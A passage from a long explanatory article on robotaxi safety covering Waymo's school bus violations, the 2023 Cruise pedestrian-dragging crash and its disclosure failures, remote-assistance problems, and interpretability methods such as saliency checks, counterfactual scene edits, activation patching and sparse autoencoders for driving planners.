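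The fairest comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Blad reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the United States. Dividing the recorded violations by that number would understate the rate, because the encounters come from the whole country while many of the violations come from one district with cameras on its buses. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered. The agency could test Waymo's comparison if it had that figure for Austin and an equivalent one for human drivers.

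Fines seem to change how people drive, since about 98 per cent of the drivers cited in Austin's first semester were not cited again. Waymo's cars share their software, so citing one car prevents another violation only if the company changes the software or restricts the fleet.

Waymo's cars have a low rate of pedestrian injuries overall, but they could still be more dangerous than human drivers around school buses, because those encounters make up a small part of all driving. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the cars are safe around buses. If every illegal pass carried a 12 per cent chance of hitting a child, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of no collision in 24 passes. The real risk is probably far lower, but 24 passes are too few to show that.

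### Children the car cannot see

Waymo also points out in the recall report that the sensors and software its cars use to avoid pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. Those systems protect a child the car can detect in time, but the school bus rule also protects a child hidden by the bus, because drivers must stop whether or not they see anyone.

A car that passes a bus at 20 miles per hour (32 kilometres per hour), takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 10 metres to stop. If a child runs out from in front of the bus 5 metres ahead of the car, braking cannot prevent a collision. At 5 miles per hour the car needs only about 1.5 metres, so a slow pass is much less dangerous, but it still depends on the car detecting the child, while staying stopped does not.

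A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows the limits of fast detection. A girl got out of a car queuing near her school and ran into the road between that car and the one ahead, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). A Waymo car hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo said its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before impact.

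Waymo also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. If the model is right, the car's quick braking made the crash much less severe. But the comparison does not show whether a careful driver would have approached the queue more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off time, whereas the law already specifies how cautious a driver must be near a stopped school bus.

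### Whether to keep driving in school hours

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused and said it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman argues that the company should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain until it had proved its cars could handle them. It could have done this without a complete shutdown, for example by avoiding known bus stops at the scheduled times.

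After the later flood, Waymo restricted its cars immediately, before it had a permanent remedy. One possible reason for treating the cases differently is that suspending service during school hours would have sent some passengers to human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. If those drivers broke the rule more often per encounter than Waymo's cars, violations could have increased. Waymo could have avoided most of that problem by keeping the service running but routing cars away from bus stops.

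## Checking the fallbacks: stopping, pulling over and asking a person

Keeping robotaxis away from bus stops or flooded roads makes difficult situations rarer, but the cars still need a fallback for those their software cannot resolve. The industry calls a fallback stop a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk may still be high.

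A fallback is also a decision, and the software makes it using a model of the scene that may already be wrong. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic but only makes sense if nobody is in the way. The car needs less information about its surroundings to stop in its lane, though doing so can block an ambulance.

Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, sorted malfunctions into five levels, according to reports it released after a serious crash (Cruise, 2024). At level 3 the car pulled over to the side of the road. At level 4 it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions, and at level 5 it stopped quickly in its lane. The more ability the car had lost, the less it tried to move, which works only if the system correctly judges what it has lost.

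| What to check | What can go wrong | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The fallback starts too late, for the wrong reason or not at all | The log entry that started it, and the reading behind that entry |
| Assumptions | The manoeuvre depends on something untrue, such as clear road ahead | Replays in which the assumption is false |
| Many cars at once | Hundreds of cars need the same staff or the same kerb space | Simulations of the whole fleet, with waiting times |

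### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the lane of an empty Cruise car, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and then fled.

The table combines details from Koopman with the timeline of Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Times count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

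| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders braking and steering for an object it cannot identify |
| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
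| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | – | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | – | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | – | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

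The software had detected her 38 seconds before the impact and correctly classified her as a pedestrian. It also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own trajectory, so the car did not slow down for the danger in the next lane.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably also have hit her. It also wrote that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This second claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that.

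### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response using the type of object, the side of the car it had hit and the likely severity of any injury. It determined the side from the object's tracked position just before impact. The woman was lying so close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

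After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The side impact triggered a milder response, which was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software calculated that the car still had to move over.

Exponent calls the car's false detection of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Its account implies that correcting either one would probably have kept the car still. Correcting the detection would be more useful, because a car with only its map corrected could still make the same mistake in an inner lane and drag someone while moving to the outer one.

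The software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so losing track of what the object was did not matter at this stage. It still moved the car, even though it had allowed for the possibility that the car had hit a person. Cruise blacked out the tables in Exponent's report that set out its rules for responding to collisions, so outsiders cannot check when those rules allowed a car to drive on after hitting someone. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The fallback seems to have worked as designed, but it was using a false description of the collision.

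The car made its final stop because its wheels were turning at different rates, which the system misread as a malfunction. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Without the misreading, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres). A reviewer who saw only that the car had stopped might wrongly conclude that it stopped because it had detected her.

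*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving. The wait could have been short, because Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One of them later reported seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing bumps.

Koopman suspects that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic encouraged the company to design them to move off quickly. A short wait after a crash would delay traffic slightly, while moving off with someone under the car can cause terrible injuries. He recommends that a car locate every nearby pedestrian, including anyone under it, before it moves. If it cannot, the safer fallback after a collision is to stay still until a person has checked.

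### What Cruise left out

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. Cruise met several regulators that day and tried to show them a 45-second video of the whole event, but poor internet connections disrupted most of the meetings. Its staff did not bring up the dragging themselves, because they had decided to rely on the video to show it.

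NHTSA received the full video within hours. But Cruise's written reports to the agency, due one day and ten days after the crash, both left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Reporters saw only a video that ended around the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

Where a recording ends can change how people explain a crash. A video that ends at the impact supports the account that a human driver caused the crash and the robotaxi braked. Cruise's press office drafted a statement that the car had stopped completely right after the impact. Its staff did not yet know that this was wrong, and the 14-second video they had did not show the car pulling over. Investigators therefore need the complete record until the car has stopped for good and rescuers have reached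 anyone who is hurt.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. It interviewed Cruise's staff and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That admission undercuts the firm's more lenient conclusion.

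In November 2023 Cruise recalled the part of its software that detects collisions in 950 vehicles (NHTSA, 2023). In its filing to NHTSA, Cruise described the defect more broadly than this one crash. It wrote that a car might pull over when it should stay still, and that this could happen after the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

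A car that waits for a person's answer depends on that answer being right. On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane on its side of the road.

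The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo, and none crashed.

The car waited for an answer, so the earlier conflict between goals does not explain this event by itself. The agent's mistake does not fully explain it either. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings, which were preliminary and did not include a probable cause.

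The question covers two things, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that the agent saw some other kind of bus, or a school bus with its signals off. Separate questions would have shown which mistake the agent made, and the software could have compared each answer with what the sensors detected. The NTSB has not published what the agent saw on the screen or how long the agent took to answer.

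A yes-or-no answer also carries no information about how sure the person is. Let p be the car's own estimate that the signals are on, and e the chance that an agent answers wrongly. If the agent's mistakes are independent of the car's, the chance that the signals are on after a "No" is

pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e))

If agents are wrong 5 per cent of the time, an agent's "No" lowers the car's estimate from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, but from 90 per cent to only 32 per cent.

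Suppose the planner's penalty is 1 point for waiting and 100 for passing a bus with its signals on. The car should then pass only if the chance that the signals are on is below 1 per cent. One "No" brings the chance that low only if the car's own estimate was already below about 16 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, a "No" from each of two agents would bring it down to about 0.3 per cent, but only if they made their mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same blurred image might well make the same mistake.

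All these numbers are invented. Waymo has not published its estimate for the bus or how its software weighs an agent's answer. An investigator should ask for both and replay the scene without the human drivers who passed the bus first. If the system treated their passing as a sign that the signals were off, their violations may have added to its uncertainty.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

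Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars already had a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But sometimes a car first sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. This time, the cars sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

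A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. In early 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each agent needs 30 seconds per question, together they can answer 140 a minute. If every car asks one question an hour, spread evenly, 50 questions arrive each minute and the agents can easily keep up. But if 800 cars reach dark traffic signals and ask within the same minute, the last one waits nearly six minutes for an answer. By then the cars behind it are stuck too, possibly including other robotaxis that will need help.

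Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this problem, because the car would have stopped, sent a request to an agent, received a quick answer and driven on. Adding more agents would help, but the company would need enough for the busiest hour, and most would be idle the rest of the time. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests instead. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

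That change makes the cars depend on the outage information being correct. Suppose glare hides a working red light from a car's cameras in a district the company has marked as having no power. The car would once have asked for help, but now it might treat the junction as a four-way stop. Tests should therefore include working signals that the car cannot see, as well as dark ones.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which shows that the basic rule often worked. However, the company does not report how many cars got stuck or how long they waited. The number of crossings also does not measure the disruption, because one stopped car can block a junction for everyone.

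### Blocking emergency vehicles

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It says this kept them from obstructing emergency vehicles at the peak of the recovery. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* states that hundreds of Waymo cars had stalled in junctions and blocked emergency vehicles, and that the mayor asked for their removal. Both accounts can be true if the cars blocked emergency vehicles before the pause. School Bus Fleet gives no source for its claim, but SiliconANGLE (2025) also describes stalled Waymo cars adding to the congestion while police and fire crews directed traffic by hand.

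School Bus Fleet reports a more direct case in Austin, where a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car. It also reports that emergency workers have intervened in at least six similar incidents. Such incidents can happen even when the car perceives the road correctly. A car may stop because it is uncertain, which can be the wrong choice if an ambulance needs the lane.

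Cruise had similar problems before its 2023 crash. Koopman describes many incidents in which Cruise cars interfered with emergency crews, and a separate collision with a fire engine that injured a passenger. After that collision, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to scale back its operations.

A rule to clear the road whenever the car is uncertain would reduce such obstruction, but the car in San Francisco dragged the woman while moving to clear the road. The emergency crew needed the car to stay still, so they used its communication system to ask Cruise's remote staff not to move it while the crew freed her. A fallback therefore has to distinguish a car that may have hit someone from one that is merely stuck, and emergency workers need a quick way to correct the fallback.

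### What companies disclose about remote staff

In February 2026 US senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) summarises the replies. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

That figure would be useful, but it does not measure safety by itself. A car may ask for help often because its software is weak or because the company is cautious. It may ask rarely because it fails to detect when it needs help, as Cruise's car did. Reviewers would learn more from the rate for each type of question, the share of wrong answers and the longest waits.

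Waymo was the only company with remote staff abroad. Half of its agents work in the Philippines and must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey argues that agents who influence driving on American roads should know American rules, and his office asks whether the agent in the school bus case held a US licence. That agent was in Michigan, so the case is poor evidence against overseas staff in particular.

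The companies also reported average one-way communication delays between a car and its remote staff, which ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas, although Waymo argued that network quality matters more than distance. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds. The same delay hardly matters for a car stopped at a bus stop unless the traffic signals change at that moment.

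Delay matters much more when someone drives the car remotely. Tesla told Markey that its staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, but it gave no figures for delay. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a similar limit for giving advice.

In response to concerns about bad advice, Waymo said its system can reject a suggestion, and Zoox said its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office counters that the Waymo car in Austin did follow a wrong answer.

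The companies' assurance is more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path through a parked lorry that the car has clearly detected, the software can reject it. But a car asks whether a bus's signals are on because it could not determine this itself, so it may have no firm evidence for rejecting a wrong answer. It could still keep waiting or ask a second person.

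Several companies said that their cars pull over if they lose contact with remote staff or the delay becomes too long. Markey's office objects that this assumes a car can find a safe place without guidance. A failure of the mobile network could also cut off every car in a district at once. A company would therefore need to show that there is enough kerb space for all of them, and that cars already waiting for an answer from remote staff can pull over without it.

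## Finding which inputs and internal features drove a decision

When a car's planner is a neural network, the recorded scene and the chosen trajectory do not show which part of the scene the planner responded to. To look for the cause, an engineer can rerun the network on altered versions of the scene and examine its internal numbers. This requires a copy of the network, so outsiders can do it only with open models such as Nvidia's Alpamayo.

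### Heat maps

Engineers often start with a heat map, which colours each part of a camera image by its estimated influence on the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, and S is one number that the network computes, such as the speed it plans for two seconds ahead. The gradient estimates how much S would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Suppose a car slows behind a cyclist. If the largest gradients lie on the cyclist, the planned speed is most sensitive to those pixels. If they lie on a shop sign, the engineer may suspect that the sign is affecting the planned speed and can test this.

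A gradient covers only tiny changes, so it can miss an obvious cause. Suppose the score for stopping rises as a stop sign becomes more visible, but levels off once half the sign is in view. When the whole sign is visible, a slightly clearer view changes nothing, and the gradient is zero even though the car is stopping for the sign. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, to the real one:

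E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the stop sign example, the sum includes the early part of the path, where the sign's visibility still affected the output, so the sign gets credit. But with a black baseline, x − x̄ is zero for every black pixel, so a pedestrian's black clothing would get no credit, even if it affected the decision.

### Maps that ignore the network

A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and comparing the maps before and after. A map that explains the trained network should change a great deal when its weights are randomized.

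Plain gradients changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, as did GradCAM, a coarser method that uses gradients at a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back to the image, barely changed even when every layer was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to the original.

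In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise which label went with which image. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape had determined the answer.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines and needs no training. This is a particular problem in driving because engineers expect a planner to respond to cars, pedestrians and lane markings, which all have strong edges.

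A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the results depend on the task. On images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Engineers therefore need to run the check on their own planner and scenes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts the check to the kind of network that finds vehicles and pedestrians, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses it for a newer type of image network. A method that passes can still mislead engineers, because its maps can depend on the network's weights and highlight the wrong object.

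Motzkus and Bernhard describe further problems with heat maps for driving. In the planner GTRS, the image-processing layers produce high values in the centre of the map that can hide the real signal. This error looks plausible because the road is usually in the centre. A heat map also cannot easily show the influence of lighting, weather or the car's own speed. Some scores have nothing to highlight, such as the score for obeying traffic lights, which GTRS sets to its highest value when the scene contains no traffic light.

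### Attention

Some networks calculate attention weights, which determine how much of the information from each part of the image passes to the next stage. The model that Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) describe in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* chooses between moving forward, stopping and turning left or right. Leaving out the links between its attention blocks, it computes

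F′ = M_c(F) ⊗ F

F″ = M_s(F′) ⊗ F′

where F is a set of feature maps calculated from the image and ⊗ means multiplying number by number. M_c weights each type of feature and M_s weights each location, with all weights between 0 and 1.

Attention weights are part of the real calculation, but they can mislead as an explanation because later layers can amplify or ignore the signals they weight. Suppose a cyclist has an attention weight of 0.9 and a parked van has 0.2. If later layers multiply the cyclist's signal by 0.1 and the van's by 2, the cyclist contributes 0.09 to the decision and the van 0.4. An attention map would show the cyclist as the main cause, even though the van contributed more.

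### Changing the scene and measuring the plan

A counterfactual test on the input gives stronger evidence because it measures what the planner does when the suspected cause is removed. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports many such tests on a planner in the CARLA simulator. The planner receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so the researchers could move or delete an object by changing one entry.

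Researchers found that a planner had learned a fixed reaction to roadworks. When they moved an obstacle consisting of a warning sign and cones into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the obstacle were in the car's lane. When they left the sign in the car's lane but removed the cones behind it, the planner did not react. The planner was reacting to the cones regardless of their position, so "It steered round the roadworks" would have been a plausible but misleading explanation of the original manoeuvre.

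The car's own angle on the road can also be the cause. In four scenes where oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass an obstacle, the researchers turned the car a little at a time. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. In the training data, the expert driver turned to pass only when the road was clear, so the planner had learned to treat a turned car as a sign of a clear road. An engineer who edited only the other vehicles would have missed this. The faults may be partly specific to CARLA, where the obstacles and the expert's manoeuvres vary little.

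Camera images are harder to edit. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used image-editing software to remove objects from recordings and then reran models that produce both text and a trajectory. They measured the change as the average distance between matching points on the two trajectories:

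D = (1/H) Σ ‖w′ₜ − wₜ‖

Here H is the number of points, and wₜ and w′ₜ are the planned positions at time t before and after the edit.

In this invented example, a car plans to stop 6 metres ahead, and the engineer wants to know whether a pedestrian is the reason.

| Edit | Distance ahead after 1, 2 and 3 seconds (metres) | Average change (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 6, 6 | – |
| Remove the pedestrian | 5, 10, 15 | 4.7 |
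| Remove a litter bin | 4, 6.2, 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Repaint a patch of empty road | 4, 6.1, 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Blank all the cameras | 5, 11, 17 | 5.7 |

Removing the pedestrian changes the plan 82 per cent as much as removing all visual information, and the two unrelated edits hardly change it. This is good evidence that the car is stopping for the pedestrian.

Manalu and colleagues also compare each change in trajectory with the change caused by blanking the cameras, because models differ in how strongly they react to images. On one dataset, blanking moved the trajectory by an average of 3.28 metres for Alpamayo 1.5 and 2.58 metres for another model, AutoVLA. A one-metre change is therefore 30 per cent of the blanking effect for Alpamayo 1.5 but 39 per cent for AutoVLA. The team repeated each comparison with three random seeds, because such models can produce a different trajectory each time they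 run.

An average distance does not show what kind of change occurred. Moving one metre further along an empty lane hardly matters, but moving one metre sideways may put the car in front of oncoming traffic. Engineers therefore also need to check whether the manoeuvre changed, for example from stopping to driving on.

### Edited scenes unlike the training data

If an edited scene looks unlike anything in the training data, the planner may respond to the unfamiliar image instead of the missing object. For example, erasing a car may leave a smear on the road that the network treats as an obstacle. The plan then stays the same, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the car had no influence.

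In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used AI tools to edit 615 images, for example by turning green traffic lights red or adding pedestrians. In one failed edit, the software put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. Any change in the car's plan could have come from the sign, the warping or the missing cars.

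Objects also leave traces outside their outlines. Manalu and colleagues rejected edits in which the red glow of a removed vehicle's tail lights remained on the road. They had five people rate three removal tools on a five-point scale. The best tool, which also removes shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61, and the others averaged 3.40 and 3.65. But a scene that looks natural to people can still contain patterns that affect a network.

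Even a perfect edit can create an unlikely situation. If an engineer removes a pedestrian but leaves a neighbouring car that has stopped to let the pedestrian cross, the planner may reasonably still produce a cautious plan because of the other car. The engineer should also test a version in which the other car drives on. Repainting an empty patch of road with the same tool shows how much the editing alone affects the plan.

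### Copying activations between two runs

Changing the scene can identify a cause, but not where in the network it has its effect. To find that, engineers can use activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a network calculates on the way from input to output. In the form that *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes, engineers run the network on an original input and an altered one, then run the altered input again with one activation copied from the original run. The effect is

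AcP = M(with the copied activation) − M(without it)

where M is a number that describes the output.

Suppose a car plans to stop at a red light, but plans to drive at 8 metres per second when an engineer edits the input to make the light green. The engineer then copies one layer's activation from the red-light run into the green-light run, and the planned speed falls to 1 metre per second. The effect is 1 − 8 = −7 metres per second, so that layer carries most of the information about the light's colour that affects speed.

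The main drawback is that each location in the network needs its own run, so a network with 30 layers and 1,000 positions in each would need 30,000 runs for one scene. The engineer also cannot learn from the location alone what else the activation represents.

### Splitting activations into concepts

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, such as a wet road and a turning lorry, so its activation is hard to interpret. Dictionary learning tries to separate them. It describes each list of activations x as a combination of standard patterns, which the engineer hopes will match concepts such as "car ahead":

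x ≈ Dz

Each column of D is one pattern, and z gives how much of each pattern is in the current scene. A small additional network, the sparse autoencoder, learns both D and how to calculate z. Training reduces the squared difference between x and Dz while keeping most entries of z at zero, for example by retaining only the largest few, which makes the code "sparse".

An invented example shows how this works and how it can mislead. Suppose a layer has two units, and the dictionary contains three patterns: "car ahead" as (1, 0), "red light" as (0, 1) and "left turn" as (0.7, 0.7). The activations in one scene are (1.4, 1.4), which equals 2 times "left turn" but also 1.4 times "car ahead" plus 1.4 times "red light". A sparse code favours "left turn" because that uses one pattern instead of two. If the scene really contains a car ahead and a red light, the code misidentifies them as a left turn.

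The labels are also guesses, because training produces numbered patterns, usually called features, which people name by looking at the scenes where each one is most active. Networks such as Motional's CW-Net don't need this step because their designers choose the concepts in advance.

### From concepts to trajectories in GTRS and iPad

Motzkus and Bernhard applied dictionary learning to two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad, which both score a set of candidate trajectories. They attached sparse autoencoders at the last stage before scoring, where each candidate has its own list of activations. For GTRS, they compared 12 autoencoders and chose one with 256 features, up to 64 of which are active at once. It reproduced 99.5 per cent of the variation in the activations.

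To interpret the features, researchers grouped those that tended to be active together and looked at the scenes that activated them most. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type or colour. Others had no clear meaning.

The researchers then linked features to the planner's scores in two steps. First, they used a quick gradient calculation to pick out the features likely to matter. Then they ran a counterfactual test inside the network on each of those features, replacing its value with its average over the dataset and measuring how much each score changed.

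A driving model can detect something that counts against the decision it makes. In one scene, the car drove straight where it could have turned left. A feature that responds to the yellow markings found at left turns was highly active, but it lowered the score of the chosen trajectory. A list of the most active features would have wrongly suggested that the markings helped cause the car to go straight.

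A feature's influence also depends on which trajectory the engineer examines. The "car ahead" features had much more influence on the collision scores of trajectories that would have hit that car than on the collision score of the chosen trajectory. To explain why a self-driving car did not drive on, an engineer should therefore also examine the rejected trajectory.

The analysis uncovered several faults. One was the link in GTRS between a car ahead and the score for obeying traffic lights. Another was that removing iPad's rear camera image did not change its features at all, so that image could not explain why iPad changed speed when a car approached from behind. In GTRS, feature 177 had a harmful influence on several scores, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it.

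These are the three features that the researchers switched off to raise GTRS's overall score to 0.593. The separate results show where the improvement came from:

| Result on recorded scenes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the correct direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Keeping enough time before a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
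| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The researchers did not identify what feature 177 responds to on the road, so they improved the behaviour without explaining it. The traffic light result was already almost perfect, so it cannot show whether the false link to a car ahead remained.

Part of the gain might also come from the autoencoder. The planner's score varied with the autoencoder's design even with every feature on. One version with 1,024 features scored 0.552, better than the original planner's 0.524. Switching off three randomly chosen features would have shown how much the choice of features mattered, but the paper reports no such comparison.

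### When a feature's name and its effect disagree

Gagvani and colleagues tested whether features that respond to a hazard also cause braking. They trained a planner that uses one front camera and a sparse autoencoder with 384 features. For each of the features that responded most to an added stop sign, an added pedestrian or a light turned red, they measured how much its activity changed after the edit and how much the planned braking changed when they increased the feature by hand. If a feature becomes more active at a red light and helps the car stop, increasing it should produce more braking.

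The two measurements pointed in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so one measurement accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. A feature that becomes active at red lights may therefore contribute little to the car's decision to stop.

Some individual features did much better. Increasing feature 137 raised the planned braking in every scene tested. Its selectivity for braking, the share of its total effect on the plan that fell on braking, was 71.5 per cent. The rest of the effect fell on acceleration, steering and other measures.

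The features also depended heavily on inputs other than the camera image. The researchers combined 9,000 images with three route instructions and two histories of the car's motion. About 67 per cent of the variation in the features came from the instructions and the motion alone. That share partly reflects the test's design, which compared a stopped car with one moving at about 6 metres per second. Still, a feature named "slow left turn" may mostly encode the instruction to turn left and little about the road.

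### A checklist for a faithful explanation

These checks apply whether the explanation comes from a heat map, an internal feature or a sentence on a display. The explanation must first name a cause and a decision precisely enough that a test could prove it wrong. A test could disprove "the car stopped because of the pedestrian on the left," but "the car was being careful" is too vague to test.

| Check | How to test it | What a failure suggests |
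|---|---|---|
| Does changing the named cause change the decision? | Remove the pedestrian and rerun the planner | The explanation is wrong, or another cause was also enough |
| Do other changes leave the decision alone? | Remove or alter unrelated objects of similar size | The planner reacts to edits in general, or the explanation is incomplete |
| Was there a second sufficient cause? | Remove the suspected causes separately and together | The explanation names only one of several causes |
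| Does the cause have the same effect elsewhere? | Add the pedestrian to similar scenes | The effect depends on something else in the original scene |
| Does the explanation depend on what the network learned? | Randomise the weights and repeat the method | The method only describes the image |
| Does the effect last when the car drives? | Let the altered planner drive in simulation | The effect disappears once the car's own actions change the scene |

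*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control machines from images and instructions, applies a version of the last check. It counts a feature as a mechanism only if the effect researchers see when they alter it inside the network also appears when the model then acts.

Before testing, engineers should set a limit above which a change in the plan counts as a different decision. If each of 40 unrelated edits has a 5 per cent chance of shifting the plan by more than the limit, two will do so on average. An engineer who chose the limit afterwards could dismiss those two as noise or present either as the cause.

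## Testing whether an explanation helps people predict the car

An explanation can give the true cause of a stop without helping anyone predict the next one. "Feature 59 was active" might be accurate, but a safety driver could not use it to decide when to take over. Researchers therefore need to test explanations on people as well as on the network.

Kenny and colleagues did this with CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) on a Motional test car. They released a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published a later version, with different participant studies, on 2 September 2026. Seven of the preprint's nine authors list Motional as an affiliation, including Laura Major, now its chief executive. Motional's involvement let the team examine a planner that outsiders could not have accessed, but it also gave most of the team an interest in a favourable result.

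### How CW-Net works

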